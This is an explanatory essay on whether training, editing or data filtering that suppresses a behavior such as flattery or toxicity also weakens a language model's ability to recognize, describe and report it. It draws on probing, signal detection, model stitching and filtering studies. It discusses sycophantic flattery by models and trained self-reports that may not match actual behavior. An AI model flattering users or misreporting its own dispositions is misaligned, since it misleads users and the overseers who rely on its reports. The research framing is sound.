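# Does training away a behavior impair a model's ability to recognize and discuss it?

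## What it means to train a behavior away and still understand it

Language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. They learn to do this from enormous collections of human writing, which include insults, stereotypes, flattery, lies and instructions for making weapons. Developers therefore train their models further, or edit them directly, to keep such things out of the answers. Suppression means any training or editing meant to stop a model from showing a behavior.

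A model trained to stop insulting people may still understand what an insult is, or it may have lost some of that understanding along with the habit. Counting its insults won't distinguish the two cases. The difference matters when the model needs that understanding for a task, such as moderating a forum or checking other models' answers. It also affects how much people can learn about a model by asking it. Agarwal (2026) points out in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* that if a model can report its own constraints, operators can question it instead of exhaustively testing its behavior.

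### How a model becomes an assistant

A language model is a neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and during training an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides this training into two main stages.

Pretraining comes first and takes a great deal of computing power. The network learns to predict how text continues by training on an immense amount of it, and in the process picks up grammar, facts, styles and the social habits of the people who wrote it. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a base model may well follow a question with another question, because questions often come one after another in its training data.

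Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more selective set of data, in this case example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. In a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two candidate answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model toward answers that the second network scores highly. Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of paired answers without the second network. Post-training is small compared with pretraining. Šekrst gives an example in which supervised fine-tuning used about 0.6 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) and pretraining used 4 trillion.

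Post-training changes a model's weights, whereas a prompt telling it not to flatter does not. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, draws the same distinction. Šekrst notes that nobody inspects the model's internal states during post-training. Raters see two texts and choose the one they prefer, so the training signal is based on the model's output, and developers do not choose which internal change produces the improvement.

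### Looking inside

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how a model processes a prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens and computes an internal state for every token in each of several dozen layers. The state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones, and the answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. These states are long lists of numbers called activations. The model computes new activations for every text, using weights that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

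A model's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in that space, so that the more strongly a text expresses a concept, the further its point lies along that direction. If *h* stands for the activations and *φ* for the direction, the product *φ*ᵀ*h* (the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed) approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, treats this idea as a useful approximation with known exceptions. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations, or subtract it, to shift the model's behavior toward the concept or away from it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) applies this technique to sycophancy, the tendency of models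 to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

To find out whether a model's activations carry some piece of information, researchers fit a linear probe. They collect texts with known labels, such as flattering and not flattering, record the activations while the model reads them, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations. If the classifier does well on new texts, the activations contain the information in an easily accessible form. The model may not use that information, however. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing, which later layers may never use. A further step, the readout, turns the information in the activations into the words of the answer, and this step can fail on its own.

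### Four abilities, and a model trained not to flatter

Understanding a behavior involves several abilities, and training the behavior away could damage one without damaging another. Flattery is a good example because it is familiar, mostly harmless to write about, and something developers try to reduce. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has measured how often sycophancy occurs in Claude's conversations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

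*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines flattery as praise beyond what the situation warrants. The excess is max(0, *P* − *W*), where *P* is the amount of praise in the answer and *W* is the amount the person's contribution deserves. *W* depends on how good the contribution is and on how good one would expect it to be from that person. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves praise that an engineer would not. Flattery is separate from agreement, since a model can contradict a user and still praise them too much. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also distinguishes echoing a user's false claim from praising the user.

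Suppose a developer shows raters pairs of answers, one gushing and one plain, and trains a model toward the plain ones. Afterwards, like the assistant that *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes in one of its prompts, the model offers no unearned validation and does not soften corrections to please people. The remaining question is what else, if anything, the training has changed.

The most basic ability is representing the behavior internally. When the model reads a flattering answer, without being asked anything about it, its activations should differ from those it computes for an answer with deserved praise. A probe can test whether they do. But a probe that separates gushing answers from dry ones may have detected only superlatives, whereas the concept concerns the gap between praise and merit. A fairer test would keep the words of praise the same and replace the engineer with the child.

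Recognition means telling whether a given text or situation contains the behavior. To test it, a developer can show the model an answer that another model wrote and ask whether it flatters the user. The developer could use an example from Vennemeyer and colleagues in which a therapist gives a shallow reason why being a physician is moral, and the reply calls it a nuanced answer that most people would not naturally arrive at. A competent judge would call this flattery. A model can fail the test because it cannot separate flattery from fair praise (low sensitivity) or merely because it rarely answers yes to any question (a strict criterion).

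The developer then asks the model to explain and portray the behavior, by defining flattery and writing a sample of it for a tutor training course. The model can define flattery without flattering anyone, but a good sample must contain flattery, or at least the sentences that training made unlikely. If the model declines or writes a weak compliment, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may just be doing what its training rewarded. A forum post, *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, describes asking GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to lie about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model said the tower was in Antarctica. It could portray a lie, but the post suggests that honesty training may have contributed to its choice of such an implausible one.

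Self-report is what a model says about its own behavior, dispositions or internal states. Unlike a question that asks it to recognize flattery, a model can answer "Do you flatter users?" without examining anything. Šekrst, writing about claims of consciousness, argues that a machine's statement about itself counts as evidence only if it is about the machine that produces it and is connected to the state it reports. A model that says "I don't flatter" because its example dialogues contained that sentence would say it whether or not it flattered. By the same reasoning, a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim of it. Self-reports about flattery are easier to check than those about consciousness, because outsiders can count the model's compliments and compare the result with what it says.

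Agarwal separates some of these abilities using the example of a model trained to leave certain ingredients out of its recipes. One can ask the model what it would cook with, what a professional chef would use for the same dish, and which of the chef's ingredients it would avoid. Only the first answer shows whether the model complies. A model could leave butter out of its own recipes but have forgotten that chefs use it, or be unable to name it as something it avoids. Likewise, whether a model avoids flattery, whether it knows that other people flatter, and whether it can say it has a rule against flattery are separate questions.

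### Two expectations

There are good reasons to expect that suppression harms this grasp, and good reasons to expect that it does not.

One expectation, called the shared-features expectation here, is that a model uses the same features to write flattery and to recognize it, so removing one ability harms the other. Features are the patterns that a network has learned to represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an everyday example of their double use: a model trained on enough Romantic poetry can both recognize new poems in that style and produce them. The architecture of the usual language model also supports this expectation. In people, a local brain injury can abolish reading and spare writing, and a different injury can do the reverse. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) contrasts this with the usual language model, which uses one stack of weights both to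 take in text and to produce it. Saldaña Ulloa offers the comparison as an analogy and makes no claim about understanding. If training makes flattering sentences rarer by weakening the feature that represents "more praise than this deserves," that feature will also be weak when the model reads somebody else's flattery.

If this is right, all four abilities should decline together. Flattery should be harder to detect in the model's activations with a probe, and the model should miss more of it in other models' answers. Its definitions of flattery should get vaguer and its examples less convincing. It should also get worse at reporting its own flattery, because it would struggle to apply a partly lost concept to itself.

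This argument has a gap, however, because one set of weights can contain more than one mechanism. Training might cut the link between a feature and the output while leaving the feature intact. Producing and recognizing also differ in difficulty. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note in *The Future of Facts* that cognitive scientists have long distinguished recalling a name from picking it out of a list, and that theories of memory attribute the two to related but partly distinct mechanisms. For a language model, checking a candidate answer usually requires only a yes or no, while producing one requires getting a whole sequence right. A model could therefore lose some skill at writing flattery and still be good enough at spotting it.

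The rival view, which may be called the expression-only expectation, is that training changes when a behavior appears but leaves the model's knowledge of it intact. It rests on the superficial alignment hypothesis, formulated by Zhou and colleagues in 2023, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) groups the arguments for the hypothesis by what is enough to adapt a base model to a new task: a few examples, changes to a small share of the weights, or a well-designed prompt. If so little is enough, the model must already have had most of what the task requires. Critics reply that the hypothesis is incomplete, because performance on many tasks levels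 off only after substantial fine-tuning or other post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to loosely defined words such as "knowledge" and propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance when it has access to the model. For suppressed behaviors, this suggests that "the model still has it" could usefully mean that a very short addition would bring the skill back.

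Anthropic's *persona selection model*, published in February 2026, is a similar account. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters. Post-training adjusts one of them, the Assistant, by promoting some of its responses and suppressing others. On this account, training the Assistant not to flatter leaves the model able to simulate characters who do, such as the courtiers and toadies of literature.

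Under the expression-only expectation, the model keeps its representation of flattery, so it should still be able to recognize and define flattery. It should also be able to write a sample of it if the request makes clear that the sample is for a course. Its self-reports may still be wrong, because post-training directly shapes what the Assistant says about itself. A wrong answer to "Do you flatter users?" is therefore compatible with both expectations and does little to show which is right.

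Recognition is also weaker evidence than it seems. In Laubrock's more exact version of the expression-only idea, post-training should leave internal representations largely intact while changing how the model turns them into an answer. That change can affect how the model answers questions about flattery as well as whether it flatters. A model might then misjudge other models' compliments even though its activations clearly separate the flattering ones from the rest. The expectations differ most about the activations.

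### Four routes of suppression

Neither expectation has to hold for every kind of suppression, because developers intervene at different points.

- Filtering removes examples of the behavior from the pretraining data before the model learns from them.
- Concept erasure changes activations or weights so that nobody can read a chosen concept from them any longer, in the simplest case by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along the concept's direction.
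- Unlearning trains a finished model further in order to remove a skill or a body of knowledge.
- Preference or refusal training rewards the model for harmless answers, or for declining a request.

The argument for expecting training to change only what a model expresses assumes that the model already gained the knowledge in pretraining. It therefore doesn't apply to filtering, which aims to keep examples of the behavior out of the pretraining data. It also fits concept erasure poorly, because erasure deliberately targets the model's internal representation of the concept. The argument applies best to preference and refusal training. Unlearning is an intermediate case, because developers intend it to remove knowledge but use the same kind of further training that, on this view, mostly changes expression.

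## How to tell missing knowledge from knowledge that does not reach the answer

Whichever route a developer takes, the model may afterwards fail a test of recognition. For example, it may say that a gushing reply doesn't flatter the user. Three faults could cause this. The representation may be missing, meaning that the model's activations no longer distinguish flattery from fair praise. The readout may be bad, meaning that the activations still distinguish the two but the answer draws on the wrong features. Or only the criterion may have shifted, meaning that the model still ranks the two kinds of praise correctly but needs more evidence than before to say yes.

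A model has lost a concept only if its representation of the concept is missing. It would then have to learn the concept again, whereas correcting a shifted criterion may take no more than changing one number. Both faults look the same in the answer, so researchers also measure at earlier points. They probe the activations and check the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no," which show whether the information reaches the output. The final answers show the effect of the criterion.

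### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures a judge's sensitivity and criterion separately. Applied to flattery, a hit is a flattering reply that the model calls flattery, and a false alarm is a fair compliment that it also calls flattery. Two formulas turn these rates into the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

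The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the judge can't separate the two kinds of text at all. A positive c means that the judge is biased toward saying no.

Suppose a model catches 80% of flattering replies before training and wrongly flags 20% of fair ones. Its d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68, and its c is 0. After training, it catches only 50% of flattering replies, but its false alarms also fall to 5%. Since z(5%) is about −1.65, d′ is now about 1.65 and c is about 0.82. The model separates flattering replies from fair ones almost as well as before, but is much less likely to call a reply flattery. If false alarms had stayed at 20%, the same 50% hit rate would give a d′ of about 0.84, half the original sensitivity, so the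 hit rate alone can't show whether training impaired recognition.

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy (equal numbers of each) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Stricter criterion | 50% | 5% | 72.5% | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Real loss | 50% | 20% | 65% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Accuracy falls in both of the lower rows, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

Training can shift the criterion by itself. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. They added a direction to a model's activations that made it more or less likely to say yes, then trained the original model to imitate this altered copy. This training shifted the criterion in four models from three developers, without a significant change in sensitivity. Training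 on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity and also shifted the criterion.

Prompts have a similar effect. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied the two formulas to refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. Sensitivity changed far less, and in no consistent direction. Tests before and after suppression therefore have to use the same prompt, or the change in prompt may cause the shift.

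The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally widely for both kinds of text. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three models answering factual questions, and it failed in all 42 conditions. When the assumption holds, plotting z(hits) against z(false alarms) as the criterion moves gives a line with a slope of 1, but Cacioli found slopes as low as 0.52. In the worked example, with a slope of 0.6, a judge that only became stricter would move from 80% hits and 20% false alarms to about 64% and 5%, and the simple formula would report a rise in d′ to about 2.0. If hits fell to 50% at that same 5% false-alarm rate, the formula would show almost no change, even though the judge had become worse at telling the two kinds of text apart.

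Researchers can avoid this by recording how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no" for each text, then calculating how often a flattering text scores higher than a fair one. This proportion, called the AUC (area under the curve), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It doesn't depend on the model's criterion for answering "yes".

### A misplaced threshold

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, September 2026) describes a case in which a model's criterion for answering YES hid nearly all the information it had about the correct answer. The study gave models sets of logical premises with a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and half contained a single edit that made them invalid. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.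 Yet a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

The probe was mostly unnecessary. The margin between the model's own scores for YES and NO was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUC 0.89), but every margin was positive, so the model always answered YES. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number to subtract from every margin, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on structures left out of the fitting. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by about as much, mainly because the examples recentered the margins around zero.

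They then varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the ordering of the conclusions changed much less. In this setting, the knowledge that earlier researchers had described as hidden was largely visible in the output probabilities. The probe beat the margin by 0.076 AUC in the smallest model and by 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters.

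Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to diagnose the failure. If the answers are at chance but the margin ranks the cases well, the problem is the threshold. If the probe does well but the margin is at chance, the problem is probably the readout. If neither does well, a linear probe has found nothing to recover. They deliberately produced such a case by asking the model where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid, and the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58.

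The base version of the 0.6B model already answered YES almost always, before any post-training, so preference training did not create the problem. A developer who tests only the finished model and finds that it approves everything could easily be wrong to blame the safety training.

### Answers in the wrong order

In November 2026, Laubrock tested their own version of the expression-only idea, described earlier, and found a fault that no threshold can explain. The study compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Each model judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Developers had not tried to suppress this judgment in any of the models, so the study shows how ordinary post-training affects a judgment it does not target.

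The activations contained ample information about whether a text came from an AI or a human, but the models' answers barely reflected it. Probes two thirds of the way through the network reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. Laubrock computed d′ for the answers from the AUC of each model's preference for "AI" over "human," and many values were near zero or clearly negative. After post-training, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments and Gemma 3 12B scored −0.81 on the chats.

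The post-trained version did worse than its base model on identical prompts in 14 of 18 comparisons. d′ fell by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Including two other wordings of the prompt changed the average fall only slightly, to 0.29, but just 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three wordings. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, before the preference stages.

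A negative d′ of this kind is the important finding because a misplaced threshold cannot produce it. If an AI text scores 1 for "AI" and a human text scores 2, moving the threshold is equivalent to adding the same number to both scores, so the human text still scores higher. The model may call both texts AI, neither, or only the human one, but never only the AI text. If human texts tend to score higher than AI texts, the model is weighing their properties incorrectly.

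The threshold account could still be right, because Laubrock's models also had badly placed thresholds. In 23 of 36 conditions, they gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, just as the small logic model said YES to everything. But correcting the threshold reveals a good ranking in the logic task and a poor or inverted one in the authorship task. Villuri and colleagues also found inversions when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. One model's margins then ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards (an AUC of 0.03), and their one-number correction left accuracy near 50%. A threshold correction is easy and worth trying first, but misplaced thresholds don't always explain why answers are less accurate than probes.

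The reason for the inverted order is less certain. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship, but the AI chat messages in this collection relied more on verbs and were more varied than the students' own. Laubrock suggests the models may have applied an outdated stereotype of AI prose as stiff and formal. Putting 16 labeled examples in the prompt improved many of the answers, so part of the problem was an inaccurate picture of AI text that examples could correct. But the gap between base and post-trained models remained in all five comparisons.

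### Swapping parts between the two versions

A post-trained model has the same architecture as its base model and starts from the same weights, so researchers can swap parts between the two and see which swaps change the answers. Model stitching combines the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other. In activation patching, which is finer-grained, researchers run both versions on the same prompt and copy the activations at selected tokens in one layer from one version into the other.

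In stitched versions of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model with 32 layers, the early layers were enough to restore or remove the base model's ability. The base model had a d′ of 0.43 on the textbook summaries, which fell to −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. A model with its first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59, and the reverse combination scored −0.50. This is evidence that post-training changed more than the last step before the answer, since otherwise the upper layers should have decided the outcome. However, both stitched models scored outside the range of the two original models, which points to a weakness of the method. Stitching shows which weights can carry a change into another network, but the computation itself may happen elsewhere.

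Laubrock used patching to locate the change within the prompt, copying activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of Apertus at layer 16, in the middle of the network. Copying the activations at the tokens of the judged text left the base model at 0.43. Copying them at the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, moved the base model from 0.43 to −0.42 and the fine-tuned model from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2, another open model, behaved the same way at that layer. By mid-network, then, the base and fine-tuned versions had interchangeable representations of the text for this judgment, but differed in what they drew from it when processing the question.

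Probes also suggested that the knowledge was present but did not reach the answer. A probe trained on the base model usually still worked on the post-trained model at the tokens of the text, where d′ fell by at most 0.15 on average. At the position where the answer forms, the average drop reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers.

This partly supports the expression-only expectation. In the lower layers of Apertus, part of the difference between the versions was in the activations of the text itself. The representation of the text survived post-training, but in four of the six model families, even a newly trained probe recovered less authorship information at the answer position on at least one collection of texts.

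### Training that repairs an answer

Laubrock's second judgment gave the opposite result. The models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," arranged in 748 pairs of one true and one false. Probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model, but several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed this.

| Model | Probe d′, base | Answer d′, base | Answer d′, post-trained |
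|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The value 4.54 is the highest possible with this number of pairs. The two Gemma 3 models also improved greatly, but that comparison is less reliable because their base versions rarely answered "True" or "False". Qwen3 and OLMo 3 had no deficit to repair.

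Here too, the change appeared at the tokens after the statement from about the middle of the network onward. But in OLMo 2 it originated in the statement itself. Copying only the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations for the statement into the base model produced 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated sentence, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation. In the other three models that Laubrock traced, the corresponding share peaked at between 19% and 45%. The OLMo 2 result is evidence against a general rule that post-training leaves representations unchanged.

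Whether training repairs or spoils a judgment may depend on whether the training data include examples of that judgment. OLMo 2's 939,344 fine-tuning conversations included 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but Laubrock's search found none asking whether a text came from an AI. To test the idea, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model several times on the same 20,000 conversations and varied only a small addition: about 2,000 news texts with the question of who wrote them, labeled correctly, labeled at random, or left out. Other versions had labels that followed a stereotype of formal writing, or an unrelated question about the topic of the text.

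| Texts judged | No authorship examples | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chats | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

The entries are the d′ of the answers. Before training, the model guessed. After training on two thousand correct labels, it recognized AI authorship well in news and fairly well in textbook summaries from a different AI, but did worse than chance on chat messages. It still had the relevant information about the chats, because a probe separated them with a d′ of 1.32, against 1.42 in the base model. But its answers had come to follow the features that mark AI authorship in news, which point to the wrong answer in chats. A probe that Laubrock fitted on news in the *base* model predicted the trained model's answers to individual chats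 quite well (a rank correlation of 0.68).

Fine-tuning on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline that OLMo 2's official fine-tuning had caused on the newspaper segments and summaries, so we still don't know which parts of real post-training data are responsible. The study also covers only fairly small models, but it demonstrates one way suppression could impair recognition without removing a concept. If the preference pairs against flattery taught a model that flattery means exclamation marks, the model might then fail to recognize a restrained, well-phrased compliment to a bad essay as flattery, while a probe would still detect the excessive praise. None of the studies described here tested this, but it would require no mechanism beyond the one already demonstrated.

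### What a probe can and cannot establish

Much of this argument depends on probes, and a successful probe is easy to overinterpret. The classifier may have learned the task mostly from its own training examples, using little information from the model. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they assign the labels at random so that a probe can succeed only by memorizing. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes selectivity as the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that a probe can extract a good deal even from random features, so its score means little without a baseline from a much simpler source of information.

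Laubrock's probes passed the shuffled-label test, falling to chance when the labels were shuffled. But a classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, above the probes' median of 1.35. The activations contained the information because it was already in the text. The probe results therefore show that the models' answers did not reflect available evidence, but they do little to show that the models had a concept of AI authorship. Villuri and colleagues found a more damaging case when they had models write their own conclusions instead of judging given ones. Ten visible properties of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted its correctness at least as well as the probes did. For suppressed behaviors, the equivalent baseline would be a classifier that counts words associated with praise or abuse.

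A model can also represent information without using it in its answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models chains of arithmetic with an error planted in an earlier step. Probes detected the corrupted context with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model variants. The same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model would get the final answer wrong, so a monitor built on them would reliably detect the error but indicate little about whether it would affect the answer.

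Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires intervening on the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes from the activations whatever a probe relied on and checks whether the model's behavior changes. Barez and colleagues point out that this method requires a way to remove one property without removing others. Otherwise, the model may get worse because something else was removed too. Activation patching tests whether putting the information in is enough to produce the behavior. Because probes alone don't show that a model uses the information, Laubrock bases the claim about the readout on stitching and patching instead.

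One failed probe is weak evidence that training has erased a concept, because the model could still represent it in another layer, at other tokens, or in a form that no linear probe picks up.

### How the form of the question changes the result

The format of a test can hide damage to a model. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, in which developers delete some of a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. Like suppression, pruning raises the question of whether a missing answer is gone or only harder to produce, although pruning doesn't target a particular behavior. The researchers took questions in nine languages that Qwen3-8B could answer both in its own words and by choosing among four options, then asked them again after deleting half the model's weights.

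The pruned model could no longer give the answer on its own but still picked it from the list for 39% of these questions in Swahili, 34% in Russian and 12% in English. For example, when asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427." The pruned model answered "the 15th century" but chose the right option from the list. In such cases, the answer's first token typically still ranked near the top of the possible next tokens, with a median rank of 3.5, but the model writes only the top-ranked one.

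Simple help often restored the lost performance. Pruning cut the share of questions the model answered correctly on the first attempt from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share it answered correctly at least once in ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. A single example in the prompt reduced the loss in Swahili from 23.5 percentage points to 5.5.

A multiple-choice question includes the answer that an open question asks the model to produce. When Wen and colleagues showed a list without the correct answer, the list did not help at all. So a model that can pick the definition of flattery out of four options may be unable to write one. A fair comparison tests the model on the same items in both formats, before and after training. Even then, the result may not hold for a model of another size. In the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning damaged multiple-choice answers at least as much as open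 ones, and for many questions the model no longer picked the right answer from the list.

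## Filtering examples out of the pretraining data

Filtering happens before pretraining, so researchers have no earlier version of the model to compare with, as they did for the fine-tuned and pruned models in the previous section. If developers remove enough examples of a behavior, the model may never form a representation of it.

### How a filter works

A filter scores each document and drops those on the wrong side of a threshold. The crudest filters look for forbidden words. The original version of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, left out every page containing any word from a public list of obscenities. Other filters use a classifier, a smaller model trained on labeled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be toxic. The audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined two word lists and two classifiers, all aimed at hateful or toxic language or sexual content.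 Developers still filter this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from a new model's pretraining text.

Word lists take little computing power but also flag harmless documents, so some developers combine them with classifiers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used both to filter out dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two terms from the word list and were kept without further checks. A classifier then estimated whether each remaining document dealt with the unwanted subject. The process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms.

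Filtering examples of a behavior out of the pretraining data may leave a model without a concept of that behavior. A network learns a feature because the feature improves its predictions. If almost no text contains insults, a feature for insults improves predictions very little, so training is less likely to produce one. This is the most direct form of the shared-features expectation, since the shortage of examples would affect both writing insults and recognizing them.

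In practice, filters miss some of the material they target, and models can learn from what remains. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray French phrases in English documents. A model may also assemble a behavior from harmless parts. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image generator trained on no unsafe images still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time, apparently by combining things it had seen separately. Further training on only safe images raised the rate to 25.3%.

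### What toxicity filters do to toxicity detection

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) made the first clear measurement of how filtering affects recognition. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on differently filtered versions of C4 (without its original word-list filter) and the Pile, which combines web pages with books, code, academic papers and other sources. They scored each document's toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier trained on forum comments that rates text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). Each toxicity filter dropped documents scoring above one of five thresholds (0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3). On C4 they also tried an inverse filter, which dropped the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

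They tested identification on Social Bias Frames (offensive stereotypes), Toxigen (subtle hostility toward minority groups), and two rounds of DynaHate (hate speech deliberately made hard to classify). To test generation, they had each model continue a prompt 25 times and calculated the chance that at least one continuation was toxic. The table gives the results for C4. The identification scores are AUCs multiplied by 100, and the last column is for harmless prompts.

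| Documents removed | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | Toxigen | DynaHate 3 | DynaHate 4 | Toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 49.6% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 41.8% |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | 41.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | 40.3% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 34.8% |
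| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 30.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 19.8% |
| Any listed word | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 31.8% |

The strictest filter more than halved the chance of a toxic continuation and lowered toxicity identification by an average of 5.2%. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, while scores on Toxigen hardly changed. Filtering the Pile at the same threshold lowered identification by 2.7% on average. A model trained on heavily filtered text was therefore much less likely to produce toxic text and could still identify it, though somewhat less well.

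Many of the smaller differences could be noise, because pretraining is expensive and Longpre and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They report two sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, and these differ by as much as 1.9 points (91.2 and 93.1 on Social Bias Frames). The drop of 8.6 points on the last round of DynaHate is much larger than that. The overall trend is probably not noise either, because average identification fell with every stricter threshold on both C4 and the Pile. The evidence for the inverse filter is weaker. It gave the best identification on all four sets, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it to anyone building a toxicity detector, but its 93.2 on Social Bias Frames is no real improvement on a baseline of 93.1.

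The decline in identification under strict filtering seems to come more from the kind of text removed than from having less text to learn from. In the same experiments, a quality filter that kept text resembling Wikipedia and books removed more than half of C4, yet identification rose by 1.8%. On the Pile, leaving out code and mathematics (19% of the data) made no difference, while leaving out books (7%), which contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources, lowered identification by 1.3%. The strictest toxicity filter on C4 did cause some general damage, lowering scores on ordinary question answering by an average of 2.7%.

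Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model to identify toxicity before scoring it, using 10,000 training steps of 128 labeled examples each, drawn from the collection in question. The identification scores therefore measure how well a model can *learn* to detect toxicity, not how well it would do if simply asked. The gap that remains after fine-tuning probably comes from what the model learned during pretraining, because AUC doesn't depend on the criterion and that much labeled training should repair most faults in the readout. Without fine-tuning, the gap might be larger or smaller. Longpre and colleagues suspect that prompting would produce the same pattern, but they didn't test it.

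### Text that filters remove by mistake

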